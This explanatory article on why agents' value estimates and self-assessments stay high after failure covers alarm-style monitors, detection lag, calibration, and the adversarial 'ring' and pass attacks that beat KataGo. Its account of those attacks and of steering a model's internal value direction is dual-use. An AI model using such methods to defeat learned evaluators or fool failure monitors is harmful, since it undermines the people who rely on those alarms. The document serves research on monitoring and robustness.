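# Value estimates and self-assessments that stay high after an agent has failed

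## What is a value estimate, and how can it lag behind a failure?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that works towards a goal by acting in an environment, step by step. Examples include a program that plays Go, a robot arm that loads a microwave, and a language model that edits source code and runs the tests. Many agents also produce a number or statement about how well they are doing. A Go program computes its chance of winning from the current position. A language model will give a probability of success if asked, and it usually reports when it has finished. *Self-estimate* here means any such number or statement.

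Engineers would like to use an agent's estimate of its own success as an alarm. If a robot's estimate drops, the robot can stop or hand over to a person before it breaks something. This works only if the estimate drops in time, which does not always happen. In the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a mistake that lost it the game, but its estimated chance of winning stayed above 50% for several more moves. Measuring such a delay requires knowing what the estimate should have been at each step and at which step the agent lost the task.

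### The value function

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. The agent's *state* at each step is everything about its situation that affects what can happen next, such as the stones on the board in Go. For a language-model agent, the state is usually the task, the commands so far and their output. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. After each action, the environment returns a *reward*, a number that scores that step. In Go, the reward might be 1 for winning and 0 for everything else.

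Most steps of a long task therefore carry no reward at all, and the reward gives no hint of whether things are going well. The *value function* does. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its own policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t \,\right]$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a task ends in success, which gives a reward of 1, or failure, which gives 0, and that γ is 1. The expected reward then equals the probability of success, so V(s) is the agent's probability of succeeding from state s. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy environment called FrozenLake, in which an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The value of a square is the probability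 that the agent, moving as it normally does, reaches the goal from there.

The term "value function" can refer to the true value or to a learned approximation of it. The true value is a fact about the agent and its environment that nobody observes directly. The approximation is typically a neural network, called a *critic*, that takes in a state and outputs a guess. If the guess stays high when the true value has fallen to zero, the agent has the same problem that AlphaGo had.

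True value also depends on how much time or how many steps the agent has left. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a history as the probability that the same agent succeeds if it continues from there with its remaining budget. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied simulated robot tasks with a limit of 520 steps. Whatever the state of the scene, attempts resumed with fewer than 100 steps left succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 18–23% with 200 steps left.

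A language model's stated chance of success plays the same role as a critic's output. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) defines the target for a confidence stated at step t as P(Y = 1 | h_t), where h_t is the history so far and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds. This is the value function in different notation. Earlier work mostly trained confidence to predict whether the current answer or step was correct. In a long task, that can differ from whether the attempt will succeed, because a command can run perfectly as part of a plan that cannot work.

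A critic is trained by comparing its output with what happened later, but a language model generates a stated confidence as it generates any other text, and ordinary text prediction doesn't score it against the outcome of the attempt. The stated confidence can still reflect a signal inside the model. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how the language model Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to short factual questions. The model forms a confidence signal as it completes the answer, stores it at the position just after the answer, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating. The stored signal explains much of the variation in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words don't explain.

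In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something closer to a critic and found a direction in the internal activations of Qwen3-8B along which the reading drops sharply just before the model abandons a line of reasoning. When they pushed the activations up along that direction, the model more often said yes when asked whether its half-finished solution would turn out right. So a model can have both an internal estimate and a stated one, and the two may not be equally reliable. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that a signal read from an agent's activations was a far more reliable guide to success than its generated text.

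### The point of no return

A task is lost, for present purposes, once the true value has dropped to nearly zero and stays there. The first step from which this holds is the *point of no return*:

$$t_{\text{pnr}} = \min\{\, t : V(s_k) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } k \ge t \,\}$$

Here ε is a small number that the researcher picks. Shen and colleagues set it at 0.15 and Rogers and colleagues at 0.1. Zero would be simpler, but no finite number of failed attempts can prove that the chance of success is exactly zero.

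The value must *stay* low because agents do occasionally get out of bad positions. They can't do so often, because the true value already averages over everything the agent might do next. An agent at 0.05 has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever climbing back to 0.5, since a higher chance would put its value above 0.05. The condition also means that one can identify the point of no return only after the run is over.

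Shen and colleagues describe a case in which a coding agent's task was lost 25 steps before the environment gave any explicit sign of it. They gave the agent a real bug report about the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library matplotlib. At step 5 the agent was reading the right part of the code, and when the researchers restarted it from that point, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts. At step 6 it ran a harmless file search and remarked that a different class must be responsible for the spacing. When restarted from there, it succeeded in 0 of 32 attempts. The first error message or failing test came at step 31, and the run ended at step 57.

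At step 6 the matplotlib run was lost for this agent, but not for every agent. The agent had not yet changed the library's code (its first edit came at step 23), so a good programmer taking over then would have found the bug just as fixable as before. Other states are lost for every agent, even a perfect one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which a bad outcome follows with probability 1 whatever treatment comes next. As the matplotlib run shows, a state can be lost for one agent without being a dead-end.

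Every study that measures value by continuing the same agent measures the weaker kind of loss, the agent's own point of no return. Rogers and colleagues say their figure measures recoverability for the policy they tested, and even a small change to that policy can alter the result. In one run, a robot arm had been stuck against the roof of a microwave since about step 207, but it occasionally shook free when the researchers added some randomness to the same policy's choices. The difference matters greatly for alarm design because a human or a fresh start may still save the task after the agent's own point of no return, whereas an alarm after a dead-end can only limit the damage.

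### Detection lag

*Detection lag* is the number of steps by which a self-estimate's fall trails the loss of the task. Choose a threshold τ, find the first step at which the estimate drops below it, and subtract the point of no return:

$$\text{lag} = \min\{\, t : \hat V(s_t) < \tau \,\} - t_{\text{pnr}}$$

The hat on V distinguishes the estimate from the true value. In an invented example, a robot has ten steps to carry a cup to a shelf. Its grip slips at step 4, and at step 5 the cup rolls off the table, out of reach.

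| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With ε at 0.05, the point of no return is step 5. With τ at 0.5, the estimate first falls below the threshold at step 8, so the lag is 3, and the arm keeps moving for three steps with an empty gripper. Lowering τ to 0.1 delays the crossing to step 10 and increases the lag to 5. At τ = 0.05, the estimate never falls below the threshold, so the lag is infinite. At τ = 0.75, the estimate gives an early warning by crossing the threshold at step 4, while the cup is still in the gripper, so the lag is −1.

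The lag therefore depends on both the estimate and the threshold τ. A researcher can make the lag as negative as they like by raising τ, but doing so leads to more false alarms, where the estimate dips below τ in a run that goes on to succeed. A successful run has no point of no return, so its lag is undefined.

Rogers and colleagues measured this tradeoff between timely warnings and false alarms on a robot policy called OpenVLA. They trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability of failure from the policy's internal activations, and counted an alarm when that probability reached a threshold twice in a row. At a threshold of 0.5, the alarm came before the point of no return in 88% of failed runs, with a median lead of 190 steps, but it also went off in 64% of successful runs. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut false alarms to 14%, but only 33% of failed runs then had an alarm in time,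 and the median lead fell to 70 steps. These figures are approximate because the researchers estimated the true value at each point from only four continuations.

*RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for robot value models, uses a related measure that needs no threshold. It finds the largest decline in a model's output and compares the time of the peak just before that decline with the time the robot's error began. Some of the benchmark's robots recover from their errors, so a model could score well by reacting promptly to mistakes and still be poor at indicating which ones led to failure.

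### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Most published work on self-estimates does not report lag. It reports two older properties from the statistics of forecasting, which are easy to confuse.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the occasions when it outputs 80%. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between prediction and frequency. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank successes above failures. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

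An agent that attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 30, and estimates a 30% chance of success every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't distinguish failures from successes. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. A threshold above 30% stops all 100 runs, and a threshold below 30% stops none. If a second agent has the same 30 successes but outputs 90% on those and 80% on the 70 failures, its estimates are badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 85% separates the two groups perfectly.

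The second agent is also overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) defines *overconfidence* as average predicted success minus actual success. Here the average prediction is 83%, so the overconfidence is 53 percentage points. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* describes the same kind of error in the opposite direction, with predicted risks of 7% and 1% for patients whose real risks were 70% and 10%. Those predictions rank the patients correctly but are far too low. Given enough past outcomes, one can correct this kind of error by rescaling the estimates or moving the threshold. Neither correction helps the agent that always outputs 30%, because its output contains no information about which runs will fail.

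Good discrimination does not guarantee a short lag. Hathidara points out that when researchers pool the steps of many runs into one AUROC, a step's confidence can rank correctly because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the episode is near its end. Only the second reason reflects foresight about the attempt. In three text-based test environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. To control for task difficulty and timing, Hathidara compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and step.

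The pooled figure can look good even when the lag is infinite. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 easy tasks and 20 of 100 hard ones. It outputs 80% on every step of an easy task and 20% on every step of a hard one. Scored once per run, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.80. But its estimate never changes during a run, so with τ at 0.5, the lag is infinite on each of the 20 easy tasks it fails.

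Li and colleagues observed a milder version in critics trained alongside language models on mathematics problems. As training went on, the critics' average output over a response separated correct solutions from incorrect ones better. But their output varied less and less within a single response, even where the true value, estimated from repeated continuations, changed sharply.

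## How late did Go programs notice that they were losing?

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In the fourth game, which it lost, AlphaGo answered Lee's move 78 with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, tweeted that the program "thought" it was doing well until move 87. He then explained that he only meant the output of AlphaGo's value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87 (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo never recovered, and it resigned.

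If move 79 made the game unwinnable, AlphaGo took eight moves, four by each player, to detect that it was losing. Hassabis called move 79 a mistake but did not say that it made the game unwinnable, so the delay may have been shorter. A later program, KataGo, is easier to study closely because anyone can download it and follow its estimates move by move.

### How a Go program estimates its chances

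In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

AlphaGo had a *policy network*, which proposes likely next moves, and a *value network*, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, has one network with both outputs. It trains by playing itself, and its value output learns to predict who wins those games, so its estimate is a forecast for a game between two copies of KataGo.

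On top of the network sits a *tree search*. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes it as trying out the moves that the network proposes and checking whether they really lead somewhere good. Each *visit* follows one line of play to a new position, which the network then evaluates. After N visits, the program's estimate is roughly the average of the values it has collected:

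$$\hat V_{\text{search}}(s) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v(s_i)$$

Here v(sᵢ) is the network's output for the i-th position that the search reached. More visits usually mean stronger play and a better estimate.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary started from a random network, played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it searched, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights. Because a random player would almost never beat full-strength KataGo, they trained the adversary first against an early, weak version, then against stronger ones, and then against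 KataGo with more search.

The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, then passed too, which ended the game. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. Its value output after its last move was above 99.5% in every game, but it won only 1.2% of them. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's own value network predicted a 98.6% chance of winning, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to evaluate these positions correctly.

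The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which learned to win by capturing stones. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary plays poorly from the start and leaves a small, seemingly dead group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds that group with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it, and KataGo loses too many points to recover.

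The second adversary loses to human amateurs, but it usually beats KataGo, even when KataGo uses 4,096 visits per move and is much stronger than the best human players. At that setting, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

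### From the last chance to the capture

In most of the games KataGo lost, its predicted chance of winning stayed above 99% until late in the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games the estimate swung widely before settling near zero. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of the adversary's wins at each of two levels of search. In each game they identified the last move from which KataGo could still have won, and counted the moves from there to the capture. They assumed the fastest possible capture but included any delaying moves that KataGo made. The average was 6.4 moves when KataGo used about 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves when it used 10 million. If the estimate fell one move before the capture, it fell about five moves after the game was lost at the lower level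 of search and about seven moves after at the higher level.

The delay can be much longer in individual games. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. In one of these games, the program's ring of stones could no longer escape after move 189. Pelrine captured it 48 moves later, at move 237, and the program resigned only then. Programs normally resign when their estimate has fallen very low, so the estimate may have dropped somewhat before move 237.

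### Overrating a position that can still be saved

All these counts start at KataGo's last chance to win. Its estimate was already misleading before then, but for a different reason. Wang and colleagues analysed one game between the adversary and KataGo, which by coincidence also turned at move 189. KataGo's estimate passed 90% before move 10, and a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. The adversary began its encirclement at move 74. For more than 100 moves after that, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that even someone who had played Go for a few months might find. Move 189 removed the last escape, and the game went on for another 109 moves that KataGo could no longer win.

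Up to move 189, a high estimate was accurate for the position, since a competent player taking over would have won by a huge margin. But it overstated KataGo's own chances, because KataGo kept failing to make the saving move. After move 189, the estimate was wrong for the position as well.

If value means the chance that this same agent succeeds from here, the error began even earlier. An agent that loses over 95% of its games to an opponent has a true value below 5% at the first move. With ε at 0.05, KataGo is therefore past the point of no return from the start of a typical loss to this adversary, and the lag can exceed 100 moves. KataGo's value output doesn't reflect this because it trained by playing itself, and a copy of KataGo would rarely set this trap.

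An alarm at move 100 would have let a human amateur take over and probably win, but at move 190 it would have come too late.

### Why the networks misjudge rings

Wu offered an explanation in a 2023 comment on the online essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A group with many liberties is hard to capture, so the network has to count liberties somehow. KataGo's network was convolutional at the time, so its layers mostly passed information between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that training produced a running count that travels from stone to stone along a group. For example, if a count of three arrives from the east at a stone with one liberty of its own, the count continues west as four.

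This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the count never reaches an end, so it can go round and add the same liberties two or three times. A ring with 5 liberties might be counted as having 10 or 15 and appear safe. A correct method would have to track which points it had already counted, which is harder for a network to learn. Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simpler method is almost always right. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right.

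Some evidence supports him. Wu found that the error disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits, in one case by swapping the colour of a single stone. The edits barely changed the score or the best next moves, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, and its internal activations diverged strongly in a few channels of the 26th layer. Wu also found that three independently trained programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, badly misevaluated rings.

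Convolution can't be the whole explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can directly combine information from any two parts of the board. The program reached the level of top human players, but an adversary using rings still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The other part of Wu's explanation, that the wrong count is easier to learn and nearly always good enough, could apply to either kind of network.

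### What more search can correct

Search can correct a wrong value estimate if it reaches positions that the network evaluates properly. With rings, it may have to play on until the capture. Suppose the network outputs 0.99 for every position before the capture and 0.01 for every position after it. If a tenth of the visits reach the capture, the average is still 0.89. But the search looks for the opponent's best replies, so once it finds the capture, it spends more and more visits there and the average falls quickly. This would explain both the long delay and the sudden collapse.

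Wang and colleagues tested the effect of search using positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. Ten came from an initial selection of positions with clear right and wrong moves. Six more were short traps, in which the capture came three moves after the decisive mistake.

| Visits | Correct move in the ten positions | Correct move in the six short traps |
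|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo solved the remaining short trap at 2.5 million visits. These tests measure whether KataGo finds the saving move rather than how soon its estimate falls, but both depend on seeing the capture in advance.

An adversary can respond to more search by setting longer traps. The adversary that beat KataGo at 10 million visits had trained against more search than the earlier version used in the 1,600-visit games, which probably helps explain why the gap before capture grew from 6.4 to 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits on each, around 100 times the number in a typical tournament between computers. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

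### How far the defences held

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues repeated this contest with stronger defences. They tested two later KataGo networks, their own vision transformer, and a network trained over nine rounds in which the attacker and the defender took turns to improve.

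| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four results came from variants of the ring attack that differed in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. A human player would find them all about equally easy to defend against. Learning to resist one fixed attack was easy for the networks, but the protection did not carry over well to the next. The nine-round network beat the eight adversaries from earlier rounds, but a separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of that network's computing power, then beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. The defence still helped at 4,096 visits, where the same adversary won only 4% of games.

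Combining two kinds of network layer also helped. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers in a network called ResTNet. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the adversary's chance of a successful attack was 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet. The mean squared error in evaluating rings fell from 2.58 to 1.07. If the values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, as is usual in such programs, a network that always output 0 would have an error of 1, so ResTNet's estimates on these positions were still poor. The test also used existing games, and the results of Tseng and colleagues suggest that an adversary trained against ResTNet would do better.

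KataGo has kept improving. The project's training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and transformer versions followed in the summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses them, reports that they misread complicated fights less often but gives no results on rings. In the *All Things Go* podcast conversation that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that the added examples now let KataGo correctly judge the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for examples to cover them all.

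### Positions that no adversary chose

The second adversary trained for more than 2,000 GPU-days to find positions that KataGo overrates. Any learned value function is wrong about some positions, and a program that searches for its worst errors will find extreme ones. So the lags in those games are weak evidence of how late KataGo's estimate would fall in an ordinary game.

AlphaGo's loss to Lee shows that a delay can occur without such an opponent. Lee played a move that AlphaGo handled badly, but he had only three earlier games in the match to learn from. The value network's estimate still took up to eight moves to reflect the damage, though one game can't show how common such delays are.

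Problems composed for human readers provide another check. In a life-and-death problem, the reader works out whether a group of stones can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes a book problem in which Black can live by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return, a rare pattern called *ishinoshita*. In one position, an AlphaZero-style network gave White a value of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. After the next move, it gave Black −0.61, which still favours White. The study describes some of the network's evaluations in this problem as completely opposite, and suggests that the pattern was too rare in the training data.

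Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, is harder still. One player can capture a string of more than a dozen stones on the next move, but doing so at the wrong moment loses a larger fight. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about training KataGo on this problem, says that earlier programs almost completely failed to understand it. In the podcast that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that programs trained on normal games badly misevaluate the position because such a string is ordinarily easy to capture. After about half a week of training from this one position, KataGo began to find promising moves that Wu had not seen in earlier analyses.

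The composer of that problem could not have had a neural network in mind, so a value estimate can be badly wrong even when nobody is looking for its weaknesses. But composers choose strange positions that most games don't contain. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo predicted the winner much more accurately in games against itself than in games it lost to the adversary. In almost every game, the adversary produced a situation that Wu expects in fewer than one game in a thousand.

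## Why does a learned value function stay high after failure?

KataGo misjudged rings partly because its training games rarely contained them. Such gaps in training data are one reason a critic's output can stay high in a lost state. Other reasons come from the calculations used in training, and these can affect a critic even when its data contain plenty of failures.

To train a critic, an algorithm gives it a target for each state and adjusts the network towards that target. The simplest target is the outcome. The agent finishes its run, and the target for each state is the total discounted reward that followed it. This is *Monte Carlo* training. *Temporal-difference* (TD) training doesn't wait for the end. After a single step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it makes the update

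$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where α is the step size. The target, r + γV(s′), includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, and using one estimate to train another in this way is *bootstrapping*. 

Many algorithms learn an *action value* Q(s, a) instead, which is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The best-known of these is Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best action next:

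$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Unless stated otherwise, success in the examples below pays 1 and failure pays 0, so the true value of a lost state is 0.

### Failed states missing from the data

When a robot drops a cup during training, a researcher usually stops the run and resets the scene, so the data doesn't show what would have happened after the drop. If the value network later receives a picture of a cup on the floor, it has to extrapolate a value from other states. The failed states that a robot meets in use often lie outside the demonstrations it learned from, and a standard critic tends to overestimate them. *FAR* (2026), a method for robots that retry after failing, avoids a standard critic for this reason.

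Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier states. Suppose the critic values an unseen failed state at 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the last recorded step leads into that state without a reward, the state before it gets a target of 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. Ten steps before the failure, the estimate is still about 0.81. The data doesn't correct these estimates, because the failed state never receives a target.

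Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, works through an example with two states. An engine has low or high mileage, and its owner can keep or replace it. The owner's policy is to replace it at high mileage, but the data leave out that combination. Rawat set the value of the missing combination 10 units too high and solved the training equations for the other three, with a discount factor of 0.9. Their values came out 7.4 to 9.0 units too high, although the true values were only about 4 to 5. All three equations balanced exactly, so the training error was zero despite these overestimates.

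A larger simulation, which modeled investment, gave a similar result. The data covered 11 of the 4,795 possible combinations of state and action. One training method left a gap between estimates and their bootstrapped targets that was about 1/1,500 the size of another method's. But the two methods' average errors in value across all combinations were nearly the same, at 7.4 and 7.3.

The errors are so often overestimates partly because Q-learning and policy training both favour whatever the critic rates highly, as later examples show. Missing data alone doesn't explain this, since a network could extrapolate to 0.1 as easily as to 0.9.

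### What value follows the last step?

The usual protection is to mark which runs ended in failure. *ReBound* (2026), a study of learning to drive, writes the standard Q-learning target with a flag c, which is 1 if the car has just collided and 0 otherwise:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1 - c)\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

After a collision, the second term is zero, so the target is just the reward. With such a flag, the target for the step where the robot drops the cup would be 0 instead of 0.89, whatever the network outputs for a cup on the floor.

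Runs also end because time runs out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes *termination*, an ending caused by the state, from *truncation*, an ending caused by a time limit. The value after a termination is zero, but after a truncation the algorithm should use its estimate for the final state, because the agent could have continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes treating the two alike as a common mistake in tasks with no natural time limit. According to Rawat, this mistake reduces performance by 20–40% on standard simulated-robot tasks.

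Distinguishing termination from truncation doesn't help when nobody labels the failure. If a robot arm gets stuck and stays there until the time limit, the log records a truncation. The algorithm then bootstraps from the stuck state, and a high estimate there stays high. Recording every time-out as a failure would fix this case, but *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) points out that it makes a critic underestimate policies that would have succeeded with more time.

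Even when a failure is correctly marked as terminal, its value of zero can be too high. Suppose a robot receives −1 at every step, perhaps to encourage speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on forever is worth −100 and failing on the next step is worth −1, so failure becomes the best option available.

In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, Kobayashi (2023) tested how much this matters by training models to balance a simulated double pendulum. Kobayashi shifted the rewards to be always positive or always negative and compared three rules for the value after a run ends. The first sets it to zero, the second ignores the ending and uses the network's own estimate for the final state, and the third subtracts something from that estimate. The table shows average scores for 12 trained models per condition, using variants of two common algorithms, PPO and SAC.

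| Value after the run ends | PPO, positive rewards | PPO, negative rewards | SAC, positive rewards | SAC, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| Network's estimate | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Deliberately low | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

With negative rewards, setting the value to zero ruined both algorithms. Kobayashi saw the same problem with a real robot learning to swing from a bar. The rewards were always negative, and a run ended in failure when any motor drew more than one ampere. Under the zero rule, the robot learned to exceed that limit as quickly as possible. It also failed repeatedly with the network's estimate, and learned to swing only with the deliberately low value. Each rule was tested in three training runs.

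In a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the correct value after failure is zero. If designers add a penalty for each step, the correct value falls below zero, and an estimate of zero becomes too high.

Emergency stops raise a similar problem. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor could end a run at any time. In one test they attached no reward or penalty to a stop, so further training should have left the policy unchanged. But they recorded each stop as a termination, and the policy shifted towards avoiding stops until its success rate collapsed. How a stop is recorded can therefore change what an agent learns, even if the stop carries no reward or penalty.

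### Failures that the algorithm leaves out

An algorithm can also have failures in its data but discard the part that matters. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found this in *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which trains agents to reach goals. To train the critic, the algorithm pairs each state and action in a recorded run with a later state from the same run, which it treats as a goal that the action helped to reach. It draws the state h steps later with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), so nearer states are more likely.

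If the agent falls over after L more steps, only those L states are available, and their probabilities add up to

$$Z = 1 - \gamma^{L}$$

The remainder, γ^L, is the share of the future that the fall removed. Standard contrastive learning divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1 again, which erases the fall from the calculation. Li, Duan and colleagues prove that the resulting value can only be too high or exactly right:

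$$\hat Q_g = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mu_g}{Z}\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\mu_g] = Q_g$$

Here μ_g is the discounted share of the future that the agent actually spends at goal g in a given run. Dividing by Z inflates a run's contribution more the sooner the run ends in failure. With γ at 0.99, the division makes almost no difference to a run that lasts another 500 steps, but a run that ends in a fall after 10 steps has a Z of about 0.096, so its contribution is more than ten times too large.

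The correction gives short runs less weight in training the critic and restores Z when the policy compares actions. For a simulated humanoid robot that had to reach a goal and stay there, the average time at the goal rose from 22 to 266 steps out of 1,000. On a course with pits, it rose from 8 to 474. Average survival time rose on all 12 tasks, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell on five of them.

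In tests of each part alone, restoring Z in the policy's comparisons accounted for most of the gain. These results are about behaviour, so they support the proof only indirectly. They are consistent with how the uncorrected agents behaved, some of which reached the goal at speed and then fell over or hit a wall.

### Slow correction by bootstrapping

Suppose now that the failed states are in the data, and that the critic starts out valuing one of them at 0.9. The robot arm is stuck, so every step leads back to the same state with no reward. The bootstrapped target is γV. If each update moves the estimate all the way to its target, then after n updates

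$$V_n = \gamma^{\,n} V_0$$

With γ at 0.99, the estimate is still about 0.33 after 100 updates. With γ at 1, it never changes, because V = V is true for any number. Monte Carlo training avoids this problem because the run ended in failure, so the target is 0.

Real algorithms take smaller steps. The table compares full steps with a step size of 0.1, starting from 0.9 in every case.

| Target | Step size | Updates until the estimate is below 0.5 | Estimate after 100 updates |
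|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome | 0.1 | 6 | 0.00002 |
| Bootstrapped | 1 | 59 | 0.33 |
| Bootstrapped | 0.1 | 588 | 0.81 |

Deep Q-learning can be even slower. It usually keeps its targets steady by computing them from a frozen copy of the network that it refreshes only occasionally. Rawat's investment simulation refreshed this copy every 500 training steps. On that schedule, the stuck state's estimate can be multiplied by 0.99 only once per refresh, so it would take almost 30,000 training steps to fall below 0.5.

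All of these updates happen during training, not during a run. After training, the network's weights normally stay fixed, so the critic outputs the same number for the stuck state at every step. If that number is above the alarm threshold, the alarm won't go off while the arm stays stuck.

Engineers accept this drawback because outcomes are noisy. If half of all runs from a state succeed, its outcome targets are a mix of 0s and 1s, and a critic needs many runs to average them out. PPO therefore usually blends the two kinds of target, using a parameter λ that ranges from 0 for one-step bootstrapping to 1 for pure outcomes. A high λ should correct the value of a stuck state faster but make estimates for other states noisier.

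### The largest of several noisy estimates

The maximum in the Q-learning target adds a bias of its own. Imagine a lost state with ten possible actions, all with a true value of zero. The critic's estimates contain random errors, some positive and some negative, that average out to zero. The target uses the largest estimate, and the largest of ten random errors is almost always positive. If the errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, it averages about 1.54. In general, for errors ε with mean zero,

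$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \,(Q(s,a) + \varepsilon_a)\big] \ \ge\ \max_a Q(s,a)$$

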